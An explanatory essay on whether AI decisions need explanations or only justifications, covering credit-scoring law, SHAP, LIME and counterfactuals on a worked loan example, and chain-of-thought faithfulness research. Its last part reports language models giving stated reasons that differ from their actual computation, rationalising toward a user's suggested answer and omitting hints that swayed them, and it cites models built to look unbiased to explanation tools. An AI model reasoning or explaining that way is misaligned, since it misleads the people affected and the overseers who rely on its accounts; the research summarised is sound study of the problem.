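# Should AI systems explain themselves, or is it enough to justify their outputs?

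## What it means to explain an output, to justify it and to disclose a system

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. Many of these systems learn rules from data that often nobody can state in plain terms. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have long argued over what an organisation should have to provide when it relies on such a system. Some want an account of how the system reached its output, while others think good evidence that the output is right would be enough, however the system reached it.

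Suppose a bank's model scores a loan application below the cut-off and the bank turns the applicant down. The applicant could reasonably ask the bank to explain how the system decided, to justify the decision by showing that it was right, and to disclose the system itself.

An *explanation* is an account of how a system arrived at an output. The bank might say, for example, that a short credit history lowered the score. A *justification* gives reasons why the output, in this case the refusal of the loan, was correct or at least permissible. *Disclosure* means handing over the system's code, parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), training data or documentation to the public or to an inspector.

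The bank can meet any one of these requests without meeting the other two. It might truthfully report that the applicant was refused because of their postcode. That explains the refusal, but the refusal may still be indefensible. Or an underwriter might rework the application by hand and find that the repayments would exceed the applicant's income. That justifies the refusal without revealing anything about the model, which may have relied on the postcode. Or the bank might publish the entire model, with its millions of parameters, and the applicant still wouldn't know why the loan was refused or whether it should have been.

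Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what the field can learn from philosophy and psychology, makes the same distinction. Miller takes an explanation to answer a why-question by referring to causes. A justification says why a decision is good, and need not describe the process that produced it. The two are easy to confuse in ordinary speech because "why" can ask for either. In an example Miller borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, physics answers "why are planets spherical?", while the designer's purpose answers "why are ball bearings spherical?" A customer who asks a bank "Why did you refuse me?" could be asking either kind of question, so the bank can answer whichever it prefers.

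Writers disagree about how justification relates to explanation. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021) lists writers who treat justification as a synonym for explanation, as a part of it, and as a separate category. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), following the legal scholar Malgieri, instead treats explanation as a part of justification, which requires naming the main factors and then showing that the decision was right and just. In that usage, nobody could justify a decision without also explaining it, which would settle by definition whether justification alone is enough. Miller's narrower sense of justification is better for this debate because it leaves the question open.

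Explanations take several forms. An *attribution* estimates how much each input contributed to the output. A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to be different for the output to change. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of a loan that the bank would have approved if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. A *self-explanation* comes from the system itself, whether someone reads it from the system's internal workings or the system states it in words. Any of these can be wrong. *Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what actually produced the output, and a convincing explanation can be unfaithful. Miller notes that if an explanation is meant to win a person's trust, persuading them may come to matter more than giving the true cause.

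### One decision or the whole system

"Justification" is also ambiguous. Huang and Grote apply the word to the whole model, where the question is whether using it is defensible at all, given everyone it will be used on. They acknowledge Dishaw's opposing view that justifying an algorithmic decision means giving the reasons for that particular decision. Both kinds of justification are worth having, so they need separate names. The *justification of a decision* consists of reasons why one output is right or permissible, while the *justification of a system* is evidence that the system as a whole is reliable and fair enough to use.

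Evidence about a system as a whole does not show whether a particular output is correct. A model that is right about 95 applicants in 100 is wrong about the other five, yet the same track record supports all 100 decisions. Developers establish reliability by testing a model on data that was not used to train it, without examining how it works internally. Establishing fairness takes more than that, because a model can accurately predict the wrong thing. Huang and Grote give the example of using health costs as a stand-in for health needs. They also point out that developers and the organisations that deploy a model must show that it is reliable, whereas a person who disputes one decision has to find the error.

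### Who asks, and for what

That person is the *decision subject*, the one the decision is about. Decision subjects usually want either *recourse*, meaning steps they can take to get a better decision next time, or *contestability*, the ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it overturned.

*Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, shows how a poor explanation can leave an applicant unable to act on a refusal. In 1980 Terry Fischl applied for $12,000 in credit towards a $15,000 BMW. The lender refused with a form letter that gave "credit references are insufficient" as the only reason. Its credit supervisor had actually objected to a short credit history with no earlier monthly payments of similar size. The credit report also contained mistakes, including a current job listed as a past one. The court held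 that the letter was misleading or at best too vague, because Fischl could not use it to improve the application, correct the record or guard against discrimination. People made this decision without a scoring model, but an applicant assessed by a model needs to be able to do the same things. Even an accurate and specific letter would not have shown that the refusal was sound, and a local bank soon lent Fischl the same sum at a lower rate.

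How much explanations help people contest decisions is disputed. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) defines four levels of contestability and argues that explanations, even combined with human intuition, reach only the lowest two. They can expose a mistake somewhere among cases like the applicant's, but cannot establish that the model misjudged the applicant. A person needs other evidence to establish that, such as equally good models that reach different decisions in the applicant's case.

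What people need to know about a system depends on their role. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) distinguishes regular users, expert users and outside entities. A loan officer or doctor who uses a system needs to know when to overrule it. A regulator cares about the whole population of cases, and may want an *audit*, an examination by someone other than the developer or user. A court has to work out who did what, and whether the stated reasons were the real ones. For that purpose, the computer scientist Bryson, in *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)*, thinks the inner workings are mostly irrelevant, just as an auditor asks a bank for its accounts, not a map of its employees' synapses. The public cannot check a model's statistics and mostly needs assurance that competent people have done so, which Huang and Grote compare to the trust laypeople place in science. *Conceptualising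 Contestability* (2021) warns that even the maker and the subject of a single decision may disagree about which justification is useful.

### Two kinds of black box

All of these people may run into a *black box*. A system can be a black box because its owner keeps its workings secret or because they are too complex for people to follow. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) describes the second kind, functions whose internal state consists of millions of interdependent values and may be beyond human comprehension.

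Secrecy and complexity are separate obstacles to understanding a system. A lender's scorecard might consist of twenty questions and some addition, simple enough for anyone to follow, and still be a *trade secret*: information that is not generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Disclosing the scorecard would let people understand it. Disclosure does very little for a large neural network, which people cannot follow even when its parameters are published. A company that responds to a complaint about secrecy by saying its system is complex has therefore not answered the complaint.

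### From credit scores to chatbots

The argument started with credit scoring. According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), American stores and finance companies began scoring applicants statistically in the late 1950s, and most of the largest banks, finance companies and card issuers did so by the end of the 1970s. *Computers, Credit, and Human Dignity* (Weinberg, 2024) describes how the scores took into account applicants' years at the same address, whether they had a telephone, and their zip code. Opponents objected that such criteria were arbitrary, reproduced bias and left people with no control over the outcome. They also thought scoring people this way was an affront to human dignity.

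Congress responded in 1976 with amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to a summary in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), the White House file prepared for President Ford, lenders had to give refused applicants specific reasons if they asked, and a lender that wanted to score applicants by age had to use an "empirically based, statistically sound" system. The statute thus required both an explanation of the decision and a justification of the system. By 1983, as the Fifth Circuit recorded, the Federal Reserve Board required that the reasons relate to factors the lender had actually scored or considered, but lenders did not have to describe how or why a factor had counted against anyone. The explanation had to be faithful to the decision, but it could be as brief as "length of residence."

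In medicine, researchers built expert systems, which are programs that apply the knowledge of human specialists. Some could print the steps they had followed. The Digitalis Advisor, developed at MIT, recommended doses of a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly larger amounts. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) reproduces its output. For the calcium check, the program printed that if the patient's level was above 10, it set a reduction factor to 0.75 and added high calcium to a list of reasons. This explanation is entirely faithful to the program's steps, but a doctor could not learn from it why calcium matters.

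When medical students and fellows tried the Advisor in informal sessions in 1979, they asked how it calculated a target and why it recommended lowering a dose. It could answer the first question but not the second. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) explains that existing systems could describe what they did but could not justify it, that is, show that their actions were reasonable by the principles of the field. Just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for, the Advisor could run without the medical reasoning behind its rules, which its programmers had used but left out of the code.

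Swartout's remedy, XPLAIN, kept the reasoning by using a second program to write the dosing program and record each step. This second program started from the goal of administering digitalis and worked down to detailed steps, drawing on one store of medical facts and another of treatment principles. When asked about calcium, the new system could explain that it lowers the dose when calcium is high because high calcium, like digitalis, makes the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm. Swartout also came to think that two of the old program's checks, for thyroid function and advanced age, did not belong among the sensitivities, since these conditions mainly slow the body's removal of the drug. An accurate printout of the old program's steps would not show this.

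XPLAIN's justifications were also true accounts of where its code came from. A model that learns from data has no such record, because nobody reasoned their way to its parameters. This made explanations much harder to provide, and it was the background to the dispute over whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation, which has continued since the law was adopted in 2016. A language model can now produce a fluent paragraph of reasons when asked why it recommended a treatment, but those reasons may be excellent medical grounds for the treatment and still have nothing to do with what generated the recommendation.

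### The positions

Some people would require AI systems to explain themselves. Vredenburgh, whose defence of a right to explanation Huang and Grote discuss, argues that informed self-advocacy requires people to understand decisions about them. The Senate report on the 1976 amendments, which the Fifth Circuit quotes, also argues that lenders are less likely to discriminate if they know they must explain their decisions. Both arguments depend on the explanation being faithful, which is a reason to want it from the system rather than from the company's public relations staff.

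Others ask only for justified outputs. A reader commenting on Bryson's essay argued that people often don't know the true reasons for their own decisions, so it is odd to demand them of machines, and that a justification at least gives a challenger something to test. Philosophers add that if a track record establishes that a system is reliable, its opacity makes no difference to whether anyone should believe its output. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) reports Henin and Le Métayer's argument that explainability is not enough to make algorithmic decisions legitimate, and that justifiability and contestability are the key requirements. Their argument supports demanding justification but doesn't show that explanation can be dropped.

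One could also require both, with the amount of each depending on the stakes. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* suggests this approach by grading the need for explainability from unhelpful to critical. A film recommendation needs no explanation, but a refused mortgage perhaps does. Bryson instead grades the demand by type: all commercial developers should keep records of how they built a system, and most systems should allow outsiders to test which inputs change the output, but vendors who are liable for the results may choose how much of the inner workings to reveal.

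The remaining position is to require little, because the burden is too great. Some critics whom Huang and Grote cite object that a right to explanation would hold algorithms to a higher standard than anyone applies to service industries, public policy or even good science. Companies also worry that disclosure could slow their work and reveal trade secrets, and that rivals could use detailed explanations for *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The credit law drew a similar complaint in 1976, when members of Congress objected to the burden of sending written notices. A lawyer in the federal Office of Consumer Affairs replied, in the White House file, that lenders already had to send similar notices under another statute, so the extra expense would be negligible. That was a fair answer about a letter listing a few reasons, but it doesn't address the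 burden of handing over a model.

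## How a decision model can be made to explain itself

Unlike Swartout's XPLAIN, a model that learned from old loans has no recorded reasoning to print out. A bank can still obtain explanations by using a model simple enough to read, computing an attribution, or searching for a counterfactual.

A small invented example shows how these differ. A bank scores applicants with the formula

score = 20 + 8 × income − 12 × missed payments − 3 × debt

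where income and debt are in units of 10,000 euros, and it approves anyone who scores 40 or more. One applicant earns 30,000 euros, has missed one payment and owes 20,000 euros. The score is 20 + 24 − 12 − 6 = 26, and the bank refuses the loan. The average applicant earns 40,000 euros, has half a missed payment, owes 10,000 euros and scores 43.

### A model simple enough to read

With a formula this short, the bank can give the applicant the formula with their own figures filled in, and it has nothing more to compute. Lundberg and Lee (2017) remark in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which is mostly about models too complex for people to read, that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Such an explanation must be faithful because it is the calculation that produced the score.

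Real scorecards work similarly. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes how the lender sorts each characteristic into bands and gives each band a value based on how common it is among past defaulters relative to people who repaid. The lender then multiplies these values by fitted weights and adds them up. Because a band has the same value in every file, using 85 percent of a credit limit counts equally against someone with fifteen clean years and someone with a two-year file and recent arrears. Gradient-boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees, can treat those two people differently, but nobody can read the result off a table. How much accuracy a lender loses by using a scorecard instead is disputed.

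A model can also be too large to interpret. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user will understand why the model made it, even if they can inspect every weight.

Even the three-term formula doesn't settle the main reason for the refusal. The missed payment took off the most points, 12. But the average applicant loses 6 points for missed payments, so perhaps only the other 6 should count against this one, in which case the low income matters more. To name a main reason, the bank has to choose whom to compare the applicant with, and the formula doesn't determine that choice.

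### Attribution

Attribution methods make this comparison explicit, even for models that nobody can interpret. The best known is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee based on a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP needs the applicant's data, a model it can run and a *baseline*, the person or group to compare the applicant with.

The calculation starts from the baseline and replaces its values with the applicant's, one feature at a time, noting how far the score moves at each step. In many models the size of a step depends on which features have already changed, so the method goes through every possible order and averages the results. That average is the feature's Shapley value. In symbols, for feature *i*:

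φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! ÷ |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here F is the set of all features and S is any group of them that excludes *i*. The term v(S) is the model's score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The right-hand bracket is the change in score when feature *i* switches after those in S have switched. The left-hand bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before *i*. With three features, this share is 1/3 when *i* goes first, 1/3 when it goes last, and 1/6 for each of the two features that could come before it alone.

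For a formula that only adds terms up, the order makes no difference, and each value reduces to the weight times the applicant's distance from the average:

- income: 8 × (3 − 4) = −8
- missed payments: −12 × (1 − 0.5) = −6
- debt: −3 × (2 − 1) = −3

The three numbers add up to −17, which is the gap between 26 and 43. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The effects must add up to the output, an absent feature must get no credit, and a feature must not lose credit when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

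The applicant receives the three numbers, with low income at the top. They are easy to misread. A clean record would have added 12 points, not 6, because the −6 for the missed payment comes from a comparison with half a missed payment, which no real applicant can have.

Averaging over orders causes more trouble when features interact. Suppose the bank takes a further 10 points off anyone who has at least one missed payment and also owes more than 15,000 euros. The applicant now scores 16. Whichever feature switches second triggers the penalty, so all 10 points are attributed to it. Shapley's rule averages the two orders and splits the points evenly, which makes the missed payment −11 and the debt −8. But cutting the debt to 10,000 euros would remove the whole penalty and raise the score by 13.

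Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* how this could mislead someone who gets a refusal notice. They analyse a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing which reasons to list in these notices. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 units of risk together but none separately. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley's rule splits the 4 units equally between the two interacting factors, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the unnamed factors would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either of the named ones. If the credit-use figure were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

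Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone does not solve the problem. Shanklin and colleagues also note that some penalties apply if either of two things is wrong. When both are wrong, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would get credit in the ranking.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's method, LIME, needs the case to be explained, a model it can run, a measure of closeness and a limit on how many features to report. It generates thousands of altered versions of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a short linear formula to the results, giving the closest versions the most weight. Formally, it looks for the simple formula *g* that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly *g* mimics the model *f* near the case *x*, πₓ is the closeness weighting and Ω penalises complexity. The user gets a short list of weighted features. In the medical example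 the three give, sneezing and headache count towards a diagnosis of flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

The loan formula is already linear, so LIME would recover its weights of 8, −12 and −3 given enough samples. These weights show how fast the score changes with each input, not how much of the shortfall each input accounts for. LIME therefore ranks missed payments first, while the Shapley method ranks income first. So even a model with only three terms can have two different, correct rankings of its inputs.

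LIME breaks down when the model is highly nonlinear near the case being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation there, and suggest telling the user how well the linear formula fits. This check is limited, because the fit can stay almost constant while the attributions change, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) found in an experiment on census data.

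A rough approximation can still be very useful to a developer. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a program that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The program got 94 percent of unseen posts right, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. A developer could not have found this problem from the accuracy figure alone.

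### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining a decision by finding the smallest change to the inputs that produces a different output while everything else stays the same. This requires no account of how the model works. A program needs the application, a model it can run, the result the applicant wants and a measure of distance between applications. It searches for the nearest application that gets that result, and the applicant receives a sentence stating what would have to change.

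The refused applicant is 14 points short under the original formula. Here are two ways to make them up:

- "You would have got the loan if you had earned 17,500 euros more." (8 × 1.75 = 14, for a score of exactly 40.)
- "You would have got the loan if you had missed no payments and owed 10,000 euros less." (12 + 3 = 15, for a score of 41.)

Which counterfactual is nearer depends on how distance is measured. The 58 percent pay rise is nearer if we count only the number of things that change, but if the size of the changes also matters, it may be further away than one payment made on time and a smaller debt. Wachter and colleagues did not settle on a measure, and thought it would often be more informative to give people several different counterfactuals.

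A single decision can have many counterfactuals. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes a rejected mortgage applicant with a credit score of 662 who gets five improvement plans. Every plan requires an extra co-borrower and a higher credit score, with the increase ranging from about 6 points to 15. The counterfactuals found also depend on the search program. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that even very similar methods generate significantly different ones.

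A true counterfactual can also be bad advice. Nobody can go back and make a missed payment on time, so the applicant could only wait for it to drop off the record. Inputs also affect one another. If the applicant borrows 10,000 euros for a car to reach a job that pays 17,500 more, the new score is 26 + 14 − 3 = 37, and the bank refuses again. Huang and Grote, following Karimi and colleagues, point out that the usual methods treat inputs as independent, which they rarely are in real life. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, add that such advice assumes the model won't change. If the bank raised its cut-off to 45 while the applicant was looking for better-paid work, the promised 40 points would no longer be enough.

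Many counterfactuals are true at once, so whoever gives the explanation can choose which ones to mention. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom a model rejects. It would have accepted him if he had one more year of experience, and it would also have accepted him if he were white. An employer could tell him only about the experience without saying anything false.

Counterfactuals have one clear advantage over attributions, which is that they are easier to check. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, observes that it is hard to tell whether a linear approximation represents a model's reasons well, whereas a counterfactual correctly identifies a change that alters the output, given the chosen distance measure. Anyone who can run the model can check the change by entering the altered application and looking at the result.

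### One refusal, five true accounts

The applicant could receive any of the following accounts of the same refusal.

| What the applicant learns | What they would probably do |
|---|---|
| The formula: the missed payment took off 12 points and the debt 6 | Check whether the missed payment is genuine |
| Shapley values against the average: income −8, missed payment −6, debt −3 | Try to earn more |
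| LIME's slopes: income 8, missed payments −12, debt −3 | Take care never to miss another payment |
| Counterfactual: 17,500 euros more income | Look for a much better-paid job |
| Counterfactual: no missed payment and 10,000 euros less debt | Pay off debt and wait for the record to clear |

All five are true, but they would lead the applicant to take different steps, and none of them shows whether the bank was right to refuse. The missed payment might belong to another customer with the same name. Or the formula might penalize a single missed payment far too heavily, because people with one might repay almost as often as everyone else. In either case the refusal would be a mistake, yet the numbers in the table would be the same as if it were sound.

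To find out, someone would have to check information that isn't in the table, such as the applicant's actual payment history and how borrowers with similar records have behaved. An explanation can suggest where to look, as the first row does, but people disagree about how much this helps a person challenge a decision.

### When nobody can read the model

In the loan example, anyone can check each explanation against the formula. This is not possible with a model made of hundreds of trees or millions of parameters, and the explanations become estimates.

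Most models cannot run on an incomplete application, so when SHAP leaves a feature out, it has to fill the gap with other people's values. If it ignores the rest of the file when choosing those values, it will score some impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with a 25-year credit history. If it uses only values that fit the rest of the file, the Shapley values will be different unless the features are independent of one another. There are also too many combinations of features to test them all for most complex models. Thirty features can be present or absent in more than a billion ways, so the software samples some combinations and estimates the rest.

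Dishonest developers can also exploit impossible applicants. Patel cites work by Slack and colleagues, who showed that a developer can build a biased model that LIME and SHAP explanations make look unbiased. The model behaves one way on realistic applications and another way on the artificial ones that these methods feed it.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Each one depends on a choice about, for instance, what an absent feature means, what to compare the case with, or which cases count as nearby. Sarpong and Commey think that when two methods disagree, it usually makes no sense to ask which is correct, because the methods answer different questions. This is right about LIME and Shapley values in the loan example, but it doesn't excuse a method that gives conflicting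 explanations of the same case when someone runs it twice, which also happens.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then compared six methods on a neural network trained on the records of criminal defendants. Ten of the fifteen pairs of methods sometimes produced negatively correlated rankings, meaning that features one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. Disagreement was at least as strong for the neural network as for a simple logistic regression, which suggests that it may grow with a model's complexity.

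*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that, on credit data, explanation methods agree more on which features matter than on their order. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but their rankings of those eight had a correlation of only 0.43, which could be chance in so short a list. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. Two lenders using the same model could therefore give the same applicant different main reasons if one used SHAP and the other used LIME.

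Patel measured how much each method varies on its own, using a fixed model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Across repeated runs on the same 120 cases, LIME's explanations were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP's at the settings tested. Patel then grouped people's ages into bands before passing them to the model, an ordinary step in preparing data. With the coarsest bands, everyone under 41 counted as about 29. Depending on the bands, the SHAP value for age changed markedly for 45 to 94 percent of people, although the predicted class stayed the same.

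Banding changes the input the model receives, as Patel stresses, so the shift isn't purely a fault in SHAP. The ranking of features also hardly changed, and the top three stayed the same in the typical case. A notice that only lists reasons would usually stay the same after such a change, but one that told people how many points they lost because of their age would not.

The choice of baseline is a more serious problem, because it can change which reason ranks first. In the loan example, the bank might compare the applicant with someone who only just passed. One such person has the same income as the applicant, no missed payments and 10,000 euros of debt, and scores 41. Compared with that person, the applicant loses 12 points for the missed payment, 3 for debt and none for income. Another person who just passes, with a score of 42, has the same missed payment and debt as the applicant but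 earns 50,000 euros. In that comparison, income accounts for the entire gap of 16 points.

Sudjianto and Burakov measured how often this happens, using simulated credit files so that they knew each applicant's true risk. They compared refused applicants first with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, and then with the people who had narrowly passed and most resembled them. The leading reason changed for 32 percent of the refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, while keeping the comparison group fixed, changed it for only about 7 percent. So in this simulation, the choice of comparison group affected the leading reason far more than the model's errors did.

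One applicant in Sudjianto and Burakov's study had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53 percent of a $30,809 credit limit. Compared with applicants who had narrowly passed, this applicant's late payments accounted for more than the whole gap in risk, because better-than-average features elsewhere offset part of their effect. Credit use hardly mattered. But when the comparison was limited to similar applicants who had narrowly passed, all of whom had also paid late at some point, credit use became the leading reason, even though the applicant and the model were the same. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change in the explanation was unusually large.

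Some baselines suit a given purpose better than others. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a refusal notice should compare the applicant with someone close to the cut-off, since the notice is meant to show where the application fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, although its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure. A rule requiring a baseline close to the cut-off would reduce the lender's freedom to choose but not eliminate it, as the two people who just passed in the loan example show.

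There are many tests of whether an explanation is faithful, but they conflict, and none is agreed on. One test keeps only the features the explanation names and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. Another removes those features and checks whether the answer changes. Suppose two fields in a credit file record the same late payment, and an explanation names one of them. The explanation can do well on the first test, because that field is enough to produce the answer, and badly on the second, because the other field still produces it. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests, and a third that checks whether attributions predict changes in the score, can each rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A lender that describes its explanations as faithful should therefore have to name the test and baseline it used and give its reasons for both.

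## Whether a language model's stated reasons are the real ones

SHAP, LIME and counterfactual searches explain a model from the outside. A language model can also explain itself in plain English, so users don't have to choose a baseline or risk misreading a table of numbers. But the reasons it gives, however fluent, may not be the ones that produced its answer.

### Reasons written before the answer and after it

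A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text so far, including what the model has already written. Developers use this by having a model write out intermediate steps, its *chain of thought*, before it answers. These steps can affect the answer because the model computes it partly from them. But the model also uses the original question, and most of the computation never appears as text, so the written steps can leave out whatever determined the answer.

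Users can also ask for reasons after the model has answered. Reasons given at that point can't have influenced the answer. The model generates an account that fits the question and the answer, and that account may or may not describe how the model reached the answer.

### A sum done one way and explained another

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The method replaces parts of the model with components that have recognisable meanings, then traces which components influence which. One group of components estimated the sum at about 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, the two groups produced the answer, 95.

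The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced the sum again in this longer conversation, they found the same two parallel calculations and no carrying.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, suggests a reason for the mismatch. The model may have learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people wrote, but it had to learn to do sums without such guidance and found its own method.

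The model's reply is a good justification of its answer, 95, because anyone can follow the schoolbook steps and see that the sum is right, but it is a false explanation of how the model got that answer.

Reasoning written before the answer can also misstate how the model reached it. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, Haiku's written steps matched its internal ones. On a problem that needed the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku cannot work out in the same way, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of a calculation. In another version of the cosine problem, the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The step after finding the cosine was to multiply it by 5, so Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which would lead to 4. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the written steps changed to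 arrive at the new one.

Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples because the method worked on them. It gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the replacement components only approximate the real model. The examples show that stated and actual reasoning can differ, but not how often they do.

### Planting a hint

To measure that, researchers use a test that needs no access to a model's internals:

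1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

When only the hint has changed and the model switches its answer, the hint probably caused the switch. If the reasoning discusses only the merits of the new answer, it leaves out that probable cause. The faithfulness rate is the share of switches whose reasoning acknowledges the hint.

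Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* how the test developed. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that suggested answers and patterns in the example questions swayed models whose reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*). When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so looking thorough is not evidence that a chain of thought is faithful.

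Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 498 questions and similar hints. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and by the main measure their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. Young scored the same reasoning in two ways, and half of the models show how much the choice matters:

| Model | Faithful according to keywords, then three AI judges (%) | Faithful according to Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
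|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5 | 56.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1 | 39.7 |

The keyword method counts any recognisable mention of the hint, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning depended on it. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve models by one method and seventh by the other. For the professor hint, the keyword method gives a rate of 97 percent and Claude gives 54 percent. Models seem to mention the professor nearly always, but often go on to argue as if the professor's opinion had made no difference.

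The score for DeepSeek-R1 is also far above the 39 percent that Chen and colleagues reported. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The two figures therefore don't show that reasoning became more faithful between 2025 and 2026.

The rate of acknowledgement also varied with the kind of hint. Claude judged that the reasoning acknowledged 79 percent of hints that came from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 36 percent of those claiming that the model had chosen the same answer before. This pattern is a problem for decisions about people, because a loan file is much more likely to contain a colleague's opinion or an earlier refusal than a stolen answer key.

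Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies ...*, studied a more ordinary influence, the user's own preferences. They asked 15 open-weight models about issues such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and included signs of the user's leanings either in the user's message or in material fetched by a tool, such as emails. They counted reasoning as faithful only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer, and not if it just mentioned the preference. In every model, the reasoning recorded this decision less often when the signs came through a tool than when the same words were in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. This is relevant to an assistant that reads a case file before advising a loan officer, because it gets much of its information through tools.

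Most people read only the final answer, which reveals even less than the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4 percent of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint and the answer did not. The reverse happened in 0.5 percent. A short answer needn't repeat everything in the reasoning, but some companies hide the reasoning, partly to keep it from rivals, so their users see only the answer. Because of this, outside researchers mostly test open-weight models rather than the strongest commercial ones.

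Asking a model afterwards doesn't recover much of what is missing. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into models' reasoning, which reliably changed the answers, and then asked the models about those answers. The models rarely mentioned the inserted reasoning. Most of them almost never disclosed it when it was blatantly objectionable. Even Qwen3-235B, which was more open about plausible insertions, disclosed the objectionable ones only 17.9 percent of the time.

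### What a missing hint proves

These results may make the models look worse than they are. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test counts incomplete accounts as unfaithful. Any short text must leave out most of a huge computation. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were faithful according to other tests. With larger computing budgets, models mentioned the hint more often, up to 90 percent of the time in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can influence the answer through the written steps even when those steps don't mention it.

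Leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of a model's reasoning false, but it matters to the person affected by the decision which part is missing. Suppose a bank's assistant recommends refusing an application because of a note that the branch manager is doubtful, and its stated reasoning covers only income and debt. Everything it wrote about income and debt may have played some part, but the applicant still doesn't know about the manager's doubt, the one fact worth contesting.

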